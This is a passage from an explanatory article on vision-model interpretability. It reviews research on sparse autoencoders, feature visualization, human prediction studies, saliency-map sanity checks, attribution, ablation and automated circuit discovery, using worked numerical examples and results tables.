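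Autoencoders can also split one feature into several or blend several into one. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that both happen when features often occur together. Suppose a network stores a cat's eyes and whiskers as separate features. Since they usually appear together, an autoencoder can reduce its activity by representing both with one "cat face" direction. A composite feature can therefore come from the autoencoder rather than the network.

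The method also assumes that every feature is a direction, but some may be curved or need several dimensions. The angle of a curve, for example, varies continuously around a circle. If a network stores the angle as a circle, the number of curve detectors an autoencoder finds may depend partly on how many directions the autoencoder has available.

Even with perfect features, some of the weights between them would be accidental. In the two-unit example, a cat changes the car readout by −0.5 only because the directions overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such accidental connections interference weights. When they trained pairs of toy networks from different random starts, only the real connections were similar in both networks. In more realistic toy networks, some accidental weights were as large as real ones, so researchers can't remove them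 all by ignoring small weights. These results are preliminary, but interference weights could make it very hard to understand a whole network's circuits.

### Can training produce cleaner units?

Olah and colleagues hoped researchers might avoid mixed units by changing how networks learn. Elhage and colleagues tried training their toy networks to resist deliberately harmful changes to the input. This reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training against changes 80% as large as the input.

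In *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) assign each group of units to one broad category, such as dogs. They add the representations of two images and train each layer separately to respond strongly if both images belong to the same category and weakly if they don't. Because each group is assigned a single category, its units are less likely to mix cats with cars.

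They first attached three such layers to CLIP. A language model described what each of 430 units responded to, and the description matched about 83% of the images that activated the unit most. The researchers had picked units whose top images were already similar, so the figure is weak evidence about the average unit. The added layers also leave CLIP's own units as mixed as before.

Tang and colleagues also used the method to train networks from scratch. These networks reached 75.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 49.9% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Networks trained the ordinary way reached 87.9% and 65.9%. The toy models suggest that networks with only clean units would store fewer features and so perform worse, but this comparison can't confirm it because training each layer separately could also account for much of the gap.

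## How far can generated pictures of features be trusted?

Channel 143 of mixed4a mostly detects the texture of fur, but a single generated picture made it look like a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. A picture of half a squirrel's face could mislead in the same way, because the feature behind it might respond to short brown fur whether or not there is a face.

### Making the pictures differ

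The researchers behind *Feature Visualization* corrected that mistake with a set of varied pictures. The term that kept the pictures different uses Gram matrices, which they borrowed from style transfer. For each pair of channels i and j in a layer, the program multiplies the two activations at every position and adds up the products:

Gᵢⱼ = sum over all positions of aᵢ × aⱼ

It then treats each picture's matrix as one long list of numbers and calculates the cosine of the angle between each pair of lists. The cosine is 1 if the lists are proportional. The objective subtracts the cosines, so pictures with different matrices score higher.

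Because the sum covers all positions, the matrix records which features occur together but not where they are. Suppose a layer has a fur channel, an eye channel and only two positions. In one picture, fur has an activation of 2 at both positions, and the eye has an activation of 1 at the first. The matrix contains 8 for fur with itself, 2 for fur with eye (twice) and 1 for eye with itself. Moving the eye to the second position changes none of these numbers, so the cosine between the two pictures is 1. Removing the eye instead leaves only the 8, and the cosine falls to 0.94. The term therefore rewards pictures for having different contents, but not for rearranging the same contents.

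If the term has too much weight, the pictures differ but no longer activate the channel strongly. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found that the best weight can differ even between two units in the same layer. They searched for the largest weight for each unit at which the pictures still activated it at least as strongly as any photo did. The differences can also be unnatural. For the channel that responds to balls, the varied pictures didn't cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls.

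### Generated pictures or real photos?

The main argument for generated pictures is that they separate what activates a channel from what merely appears alongside it. The photos that most activate a feather detector will probably show birds, so a viewer can't tell from them whether the channel responds to feathers, beaks or blue sky. Optimization adds only what increases the activation, so it should leave out the sky.

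Photos show what activates a channel weakly or moderately, while a generated picture usually shows an extreme, often with a much higher activation than any photo. Photos are also the kind of image the network has to classify. *Feature Visualization* places the methods on a scale, with unconstrained optimization at one end and a search through real photos at the other. Stronger constraints make the generated pictures more realistic but reintroduce the accidental associations found in photos.

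Researchers also chose many of the constraints because they made the pictures easier for people to understand, according to an undated essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems, a research project. A clear picture is therefore weak evidence that the channel has a clear meaning. The essay describes such pictures as exploratory work, which can suggest a hypothesis about a channel but can't confirm it.

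### Can people predict a channel's response?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether generated or real images better help people predict what activates a channel of InceptionV1. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated the channel and nine from the opposite end of its range, either all generated or all real. They then chose which of two new photos, one from each end, strongly activated the channel.

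This task may favour real photos, because the two test images are also photos with extreme activations. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task that should suit generated pictures better. They took a photo that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square covering about a sixth of the image. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

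| Task | Generated pictures | Real photos | No reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the activating photo (10 people) | 82% | 92% | Near 50% |
| Same task, second experiment (23 people) | 72% | 91% | – |
| Same task, one reference image | 65% | 73% | – |
| Choose the less damaging square (50 people per condition) | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

In the first task, participants were also more confident with real photos and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. People familiar with convolutional networks did no better than others. Participants did only slightly better on channels that earlier researchers had singled out as easy to interpret than on random ones, so the pictures in publications may be fairly representative.

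The second task weakens the case for generated pictures more, because they were supposed to be good at separating causes from correlates. They helped participants a little, but no more than photos did. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden was correct 63% of the time, without any reference images. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. However, a square of fixed size is a crude way to remove a feature, and some channels were hard to understand from any kind of image.

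In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the first task with nine models, ranging in size from InceptionV1 (6.8 million weights) to a ConvNeXt (89 million). They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks. None of the newer or larger models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Real photos were more helpful than generated pictures in every model where the researchers compared the two. They left vision transformers out of that comparison because there was no generally accepted way to generate pictures for them.

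The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the models by choosing test photos from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Scores with real photos fell sharply, and scores with generated pictures fell almost to chance. A picture of what activates a unit most may be nearly useless for recognizing photos that activate it strongly but not maximally.

### Ruling out the wrong photo

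People can do better than chance on the two-photo task without understanding the feature. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating reference photos with ones from the middle of the activation range, which give almost no information about the feature. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32. They could rule out the photo that looked like the weakly activating references.

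ResNet-50 originally scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%, but ViT-B/32 scores higher if both are measured from these baselines. Small differences between models on this task are therefore unreliable. The advantage of real photos over generated pictures is better supported, because it also appeared when participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones.

The same problem probably affects an automated version of the task, which Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, built from a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. It calculates the probability of a correct choice as

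p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(d₁ − d₂)))

Here d₁ is how much more the correct photo resembles the strongly activating references than the weakly activating ones, d₂ is the same difference for the wrong photo, and α is a constant fitted to human answers. If the wrong photo resembles the weakly activating references, d₂ is lower, so evidence against the wrong photo also raises the program's score.

The automated scores correlated strongly with the human ones, at 0.98 across models and 0.80 across units. This let the researchers score more than 70 million units in 835 models, mostly using real photos as references. InceptionV1 scored highest, and models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to score lower. An exploratory comparison found no systematic difference between a layer's own units and the directions from sparse autoencoders.

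### Confident but wrong

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-photo task with two others. For each feature, participants saw a generated picture, nine photos and heat maps showing where the feature was active in them. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photo. Others described the feature in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers, and the analysis covered 377 people.

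A clicking score of 50 corresponds to a place with average activation and 100 to the most active place. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions were. These are the five models of the same basic size:

| Model | Clicking score | Agreement | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
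| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though they located those features least accurately and agreed least about what they were. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether someone has interpreted a picture correctly. Participants saw the generated picture, the photos and the heat maps together, so the study can't show how much the generated picture helped.

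Features that were active in a small area were easier to interpret. DINOv2 and SigLIP did much better than the supervised model on the visual anagrams, so features that help relate distant parts may be harder for people to interpret. Six models are too few to establish that.

### Does the network process the pictures like photos?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested the pictures on the network instead of on people. They generated pictures for classes in the last layer of InceptionV1, where the intended meaning of each unit is known. They then ran these pictures and real photos through the network and measured how strongly the activations in each layer correlated. To compare layers, they put the results on a common scale:

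relative similarity = (g − d) / (s − d)

where g is the average correlation between a generated picture and photos of its class, s is the correlation between photos of the same class, and d is the correlation between photos of different classes. A cat picture that activates a layer just as cat photos do scores 1. One that resembles cat photos no more than a pizza photo does scores 0.

The pictures scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, and higher only in the last third. Different colours and textures could explain the low scores in the early layers, but scores stayed low even in layers that respond to parts of objects.

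Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the pictures don't explain how networks process natural images, but that is too general a conclusion from a test of class pictures in one network. Pictures for a channel in mixed4a might explain more, and a correlation across a whole layer could miss a few shared units that matter a lot for the class. Still, the result makes a class picture poor evidence of how the middle layers recognize that class in photos. Someone with access to a network can also alter it so that its pictures mislead while its classifications of photos hardly change.

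### What the maximum leaves out

Geirhos and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for caution, which is that the highest and lowest points of a function reveal little about its other values. Suppose two units each take two pixel values, x and y, between 0 (black) and 1 (white):

A = 0.9x + 0.1y

B = 0.1x + 0.9y

Units A and B both reach their maximum of 1 when pixels x and y are white, and their minimum of 0 when both pixels are black, so optimization generates the same pictures for both units. But if x is white and y is black, A outputs 0.9 and B outputs 0.1. Someone with only the pictures could do no better than guess 0.5 for each unit.

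Geirhos and colleagues prove that knowing which images activate a unit most and least can't guarantee a better prediction of its response to other images than always guessing the midpoint. That guess is never wrong by more than half the unit's range. For any rule that predicts activations from the two extremes, there is a function with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least that much on some image. This holds for neural networks in general, including trained ones. A guarantee needs much stronger assumptions, such as that the unit computes a linear function of a single variable.

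The proof concerns the worst case, and generated pictures may be more reliable for the units that training produces. Borowski and colleagues' participants did far better than chance with generated pictures. The proof also covers only predictions made from the pictures alone. Anyone who could see the weights of A and B would immediately be able to tell them apart.

### Better pictures

Defenders of generated pictures don't generally claim that the pictures are enough on their own. *Feature Visualization* says that by itself the method "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". The method was one of seven kinds of evidence for the curve detectors. Geirhos and colleagues also think the pictures are useful for exploring a network, and recommend always combining them with other methods, including real photos. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much a picture can confirm.

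Another reply is to generate pictures that are closer to what the network normally processes. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* replaces the search for a maximum with a way of drawing samples. It starts from the probability p(x) of each image x among natural photos and shifts it towards images that activate the feature:

q(x) = p(x) × exp(βs(x)) / Z

Here s(x) is the feature's activation, β sets the strength of the shift, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one is closest to the distribution of natural photos in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

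For example, suppose there are only three kinds of image and β is 1:

| Image | Probability before | Activation | Before × exp(activation) | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 30.7% |
| Dog fur | 0.1 | 3 | 2.01 | 68.5% |
| Coloured static | 0.000001 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.8% |

Unconstrained optimization would produce static, because static has the highest activation. The new method would mostly produce dog fur. In practice, a diffusion model keeps the picture close to natural photos while the program nudges it towards a higher activation at each step.

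The researchers tried this on 100 random features from DINOv3, found with a variant of a sparse autoencoder. Four people and two AI models saw four pictures per feature from each of three methods. Without knowing which method had produced the pictures, they rated how clear the shared meaning was on a scale from 1 to 4. The people gave the new method an average of 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO, which limits the wave patterns in the picture, and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, which searches for text prompts. Pictures from all three methods activated the features about equally strongly, so the new method produced clearer pictures without losing much activation.

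But raters can find a shared meaning in pictures and still be unable to predict how the feature responds to new photos, and this study didn't test whether they could. The raters also didn't rate real photos, which had beaten generated pictures in the earlier experiments. The method is slower than ordinary optimization and needs more memory. It favors natural-looking images, which could hide unnatural patterns that the network uses, and the diffusion model, like other learned generators, may add things that usually accompany a feature.

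## How can one find out what a decision rested on?

A generated picture shows what could activate a feature, which leaves open what the feature did for a particular photo. Someone who says that the label "dog" rested on a squirrel-like feature might be making any of three claims:

- The feature was active in the photo.
- It contributed to the dog score.
- The label would have been different without it.

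Researchers can tell whether a feature was active by recording its activation while the network processes the photo. Attribution methods estimate how much the feature contributed to the label. Researchers test whether the label depended on the feature by silencing part of the network and running the photo again, which is called ablation.

A feature can be active without contributing to a decision, or contribute without being needed for it. The invented squirrel-like cheek added 0.6 to the dog score, but removing it changed the label only when the main competing label was fur coat. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks.

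### Heat maps of important pixels

The most common form of attribution is a heat map, or saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most for a label. The simplest kind shows the gradient of the class's logit, which measures how sensitive the logit is to each pixel.

Sensitivity is not the same as contribution. Suppose a score equals the evidence x for an eye until x reaches 1, and then stays at 1. In a photo with x = 2, the gradient is 0, so the eye gets no credit, although the score would be 0 without it. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient over the whole way from a baseline x₀, which stands for the absence of the feature:

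contribution = (x − x₀) × average gradient between x₀ and x

From 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for half the way and 0 for the rest. Its average is 0.5, so the eye's contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the entire score.

Heat maps look convincing because they usually highlight the object. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, redrawing the maps at each stage. If a map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the trained weights do.

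| Method | What the map displays | With random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity of the logit to each pixel | Changes |
| GradCAM | A coarse map from the gradient at the last convolutional layer | Changes |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU | Hardly changes |
| Guided GradCAM | Guided backpropagation multiplied by GradCAM | Hardly changes |
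| Integrated gradients | Contribution relative to a baseline | Looks similar, but the signs change |

The integrated-gradients map for a photo of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's outline after several of the network's blocks had random weights. The method multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, so the photo itself shows through. The evidence for and against the label was scrambled, but a viewer would not notice this from the outline. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, also produced pictures much like those from guided backpropagation.

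In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image, although the labels had nothing to do with what the images showed.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the results of the random-weight test depend on the images. It used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these pictures and gave a visibly different map for a network with random weights. Its failures in the original test therefore don't make it useless for every task.

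Passing the test doesn't show that a map is right, either. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new vision transformer, found that the maps changed a great deal, and concluded that they highlight what the model uses. That conclusion is too strong, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

Even a correct heat map would help only a little with the squirrel in the dog. It could highlight the dog's eye and cheek, but it could not show which feature the network had computed from them.

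### Credit for a named feature

Olah and Satyanarayan object that a single pixel means little apart from its neighbours, and that a heat map usually covers only one class. They assign credit to channels inside InceptionV1 instead:

contribution of channel j to class k ≈ aⱼ × ∂zₖ/∂aⱼ

Here aⱼ is the channel's activation and zₖ is the class's logit. The result is exact in the last layer and approximate in earlier ones. For a direction that spans several channels, the contribution is the direction's strength times the dot product of the direction and the channels' gradients.

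For a photo of a puppy and a kitten, Olah and Satyanarayan compared the evidence for "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat". They could then show where in the photo each channel was active, which combines what the channel detects with the location information of a heat map.

There isn't always one correct way to divide the credit. Suppose a unit computes max(0, a + b − 1), and a and b are both 1, so its output is 1. If both start at 0 and a is raised to 1 first, the output stays at 0 until b is raised too, so b seems to deserve all the credit. If b is raised first, a seems to deserve it. Olah and Satyanarayan call this path dependence. They think it matters little between neighbouring layers, where the computation is almost linear, and in their experience credit is more consistent for high-level features than for pixels. They didn't measure how large the problem is.

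### Switching channels off

Ablation avoids having to divide credit, because it measures what happens when a part is missing. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* reports such tests on a VGG-16 network trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene. The researchers set channels in its last convolutional layer to zero, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell one class from all the others. They used the training photos to rank the channels by how much removing each one alone reduced performance, then tested the ranking on separate photos.

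| Channels left, out of 512 | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Chance | 50% | 0.27% |

The four most important channels respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. When the researchers repeated the experiment for every class, removing that class's 20 most important channels reduced accuracy to 53.0% on average. Removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

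For this task, a few channels are both necessary and nearly enough. Overall accuracy would have hidden the effect, because ski resorts are only one class in 365. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) therefore records both the drop in overall accuracy and the largest drop for any single class for each unit. But the ski resort test compares one class with all the others combined, so it doesn't show which scenes the damaged network confuses with ski resorts.

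### When silencing misleads

A network may have two features that can each substitute for the other. Suppose a score is the smaller of 1 and a + b, where a and b are features that both have an activation of 1. Removing either one leaves the score at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. The gradient of the score with respect to each is also 0, so gradient-based attribution would miss them too.

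*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found a real pair like this in a small network that recognizes digits. The network misclassified many sixes when the researchers removed units 12 and 19 together, but not when they removed either one alone. Testing every pair of channels in a layer of 512 would take 130,816 ablations, and testing every larger group soon becomes impossible.

Ablation can also exaggerate a channel's importance. Suppose a channel has an activation of 5 for every photo. It carries no information about what a photo shows, but training has set the next layer's biases to account for it. Setting the activation to zero shifts every total it feeds into and may change many labels. Replacing it with its average, also 5, changes nothing. Researchers can use averages or activations from another photo to keep the values more realistic, but the choice affects what they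 are testing. Using the activation from a photo of bananas tests the effect of having the feature as it is in that photo, which is different from testing the effect of removing the feature.

### Finding circuits automatically

Silencing channels in one layer shows that they matter, but not how earlier layers feed them. Researchers traced InceptionV1's car and dog-head circuits by hand, which is slow. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* automates the work:

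1. Choose photos that show the concept, such as 100 photos of cars.
2. For every pair of channels in neighbouring layers, multiply the earlier channel's activation by the rate at which it changes the later channel's activity. Average the result over the photos.
3. Decide how many channels to keep in each layer, and start with those that have the highest totals.
4. Sweep back and forth through the layers, each time keeping the channels with the strongest connections to those kept next door, until the selection stops changing.

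With five channels per layer, this recovered all four channels of the car circuit that researchers had found by hand in mixed4b and mixed4c, along with other channels that respond to cars.

To test the method where the right answer was known, the researchers retrained InceptionV1 on composite images. Each showed two ImageNet photos, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas, on a plain background, with a label naming both. They then removed the circuit for one object. Without its sports car circuit, the network still recognized the loafer in an image of a sports car and a loafer, but not the car. It spread its probability about evenly over the labels that included "loafer".

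Choosing channels by activation alone had much less effect, and choosing them by the size of their weights had almost none. Many channels were strongly active but hardly affected the answer, so activation is a poor measure of how much a channel contributes. The composites are an easy case, though, because the two objects never touch and the background contains no evidence.

In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) look for several smaller circuits active for a single photo. They start from channels whose activation for that photo is in the top 1% across photos. They link a channel to one in the next layer if silencing the first greatly reduces the second's activation and many of the same photos strongly activate both. For a photo of a scoreboard, they found 17 circuits, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock.

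Across 100 photos, silencing these circuits in ResNet-50 reduced the average logit from 17.17 to 6.41, while silencing the same number of random channels reduced it only to 15.66. The circuits clearly contain much of what produces the score, but the label might have stayed the same if the other classes' logits also fell.

### Do the circuits survive a change of photos?

A circuit for "crocodile" should not depend on which crocodile photos the researcher happened to choose, but replacing a few of them can change it considerably. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this by running a discovery method 1,000 times, each time leaving out every photo with a probability of 60%. They keep a channel only if they can be confident that it would appear in more than 95% of such runs. This guarantees that its place in the circuit is safe against a certain number of added,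 removed or replaced photos:

r = log(1.5 − 0.95) / log(0.6), rounded down

The result is 1, so with these settings the guarantee covers a change to a single photo. Stricter settings can cover more changes, up to 59 in one case, but they need more photos to work well.

Anani and colleagues measured faithfulness, or how well a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour, by setting every channel outside the circuit to zero and testing the circuit on photos of its own class. In ResNet-101, their circuits reached 95% accuracy with 34% of the channels. Ordinary circuits reached 83% with 70% of the channels, and the full network scored 78%.

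A circuit that does better than the network it comes from should raise suspicion. Each circuit is tested only on photos of its own class, so a crocodile circuit would score 100% if it always answered "crocodile". On the difficult photos of ImageNet-A, the circuits scored 94% and the full network 7%, so the circuits can't be explaining the network's answers there, which were nearly all wrong. For "digital watch", the method left out channels that respond to hands and wrists. That makes the circuit a cleaner watch detector, but a less complete account of the network if the network uses wrists as evidence for watches.

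Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, search for connections in vision transformers rather than channels. Their nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, the small networks that process each patch separately. An edge carries one node's output to a later node through the residual stream. The search works like this:

1. Take photos of a class that the model labels correctly, and make a copy of each in which an image generator has painted over the object with plausible background.
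2. Replace the signal on one edge with the signal from the painted copy.
3. If the class's logit hardly changes, leave the replacement in place. Otherwise, restore the original signal and keep the edge in the circuit.
4. Repeat this for the other edges.

The circuits kept nearly all of a supervised ViT-B's accuracy on their class with fewer than 10% of its edges. The replacement signals come from a natural-looking picture, so they are probably less disruptive than zeros. But the painted copy has the same background as the original, so every edge still carries evidence from the background. If a bird feeder provided half the evidence for "hummingbird", the circuit would not need to include the edges that carry that evidence. Żukowska and colleagues chose this design to concentrate on the object.

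Circuits from different samples of the same class overlapped by 0.6 to 0.8, measured as the number of edges they shared divided by the number of distinct edges across both. Two circuits of 100 edges each would therefore share about 75 to 89. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy, meaning that several overlapping circuits can do the same job. This is plausible given the backup units in smaller networks, but an unstable search for circuits could produce the same pattern.

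| Method | Node | Edge | Test of faithfulness | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* | Channel | Activation times gradient | Loss of the concept when the circuit is cut | Set by the researcher |
| Kwon and colleagues | Channel | Effect of silencing, plus shared photos | Fall in the logit when the circuit is silenced | Varies by photo |
| Anani and colleagues | Channel | Any connection between kept channels | Accuracy with the other channels at zero | 34% of channels |
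| Żukowska and colleagues | Attention head or MLP block | Connection through the residual stream | Accuracy with the other signals from painted copies | Under 10% of edges |

### Tracing the squirrel in the dog

These methods can be combined to investigate the hypothetical dog photo:

1. **Find the active direction.** Run the photo through the network and list the features that are unusually active compared with other photos. If the channels have mixed meanings, use a sparse autoencoder to separate them. Note where in the photo the squirrel-like feature is active.
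2. **Check it on real images.** Collect photos that activate the feature weakly, moderately and strongly, and sort them without looking at the activations. Include plenty of dogs and squirrels.
3. **Compute its contribution.** Compare its effect on the dog logit with its effect on named alternatives, including fox squirrel, the runner-up and something that isn't an animal.
4. **Silence it.** Subtract the feature from the layer's activations and run the remaining layers. Record the label and the gaps between logits, then do the same with random directions of equal strength. If nothing changes, silence similar features along with it, in case one is a backup.
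5. **Change the image.** Replace the dog's eye and cheek with those of another dog, with plain fur and with those of a squirrel. Then move them to the dog's flank. Make equally large cuts elsewhere in the photo, to measure the effect of the editing itself.

Different readings of the squirrel-like picture predict different results:

| Reading | Real photos that activate the feature | Effect on dog's lead | Changing the image |
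|---|---|---|---|
| A part that dogs and squirrels share | Faces of both | Raises it over fur coat, but not necessarily over squirrel | Another dog's eye and cheek keep the feature active, and plain fur doesn't |
| Squirrel evidence that other features outweigh | Mostly squirrels | Lowers it over squirrel, so silencing the feature widens the lead | A real squirrel's cheek strengthens the feature and may change the label |
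| A second, unrelated meaning, such as a collar | Squirrels in some, collars in others | Could go either way | Covering the collar stops the response, and covering the face doesn't |
| No role in the label | Could be anything | Close to zero for every serious rival | The feature may change, but the label and the gaps hardly do |

Moving the eye and cheek tests whether their position matters. If the feature stays active on the flank and dog's score lead is unchanged, the network is probably just adding up parts. If the feature stays active but the lead shrinks, a later layer probably uses the arrangement. If the feature itself disappears, it may depend on the rest of the face.

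In the closest published case, Kwon and colleagues investigated why ResNet-50 had labelled a photo of a schipperke, a small black dog, "soccer ball". Silencing a circuit associated with photos that looked like soccer balls raised the schipperke logit, and so did doubling the activations of a circuit that responded to schipperke features. This supports the idea that soccer-ball features were competing with dog features. However, these experiments cover only the steps inside the network, and a higher schipperke logit corrects the label only if it exceeds the soccer-ball logit.

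### One photo or the whole class?

An explanation that is right for one photo can be wrong for the class as a whole. Olah and Satyanarayan grouped units to simplify their displays, but each set of groups fits only the photo it came from. *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) also fits each explanation to a single photo, by searching for the smallest region that still gets the same label from the classifier. For a photo of an Entlebucher, a Swiss mountain dog, about 5% of the pixels were enough for ResNet-18, and its probability for the label rose from 0.26 to 0.53 when the rest were removed.

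In another dog photo, the region included the leash. This suggests that the network uses leashes as evidence for dogs, though it may not need one to recognize a dog. Suhail and colleagues point out that a network learns many rules, any of several of which may be enough for a given photo. A small region that keeps the label is therefore one sufficient set of evidence, and a different search might find another.

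Results for a class don't necessarily apply to each photo. The snow channel matters for ski resorts in general, but it can't have contributed to the label of a summer photo in which it was inactive. To make a claim about dog photos in general, a researcher would have to choose the feature and the method of silencing it in advance, then test them on new dog photos. If silencing the squirrel-like feature changed the label in 3 photos out of 100, the label depended on it in those three. In the other 97, the feature might still have contributed to the label, another feature might have made up for its loss, or it might have been inactive.
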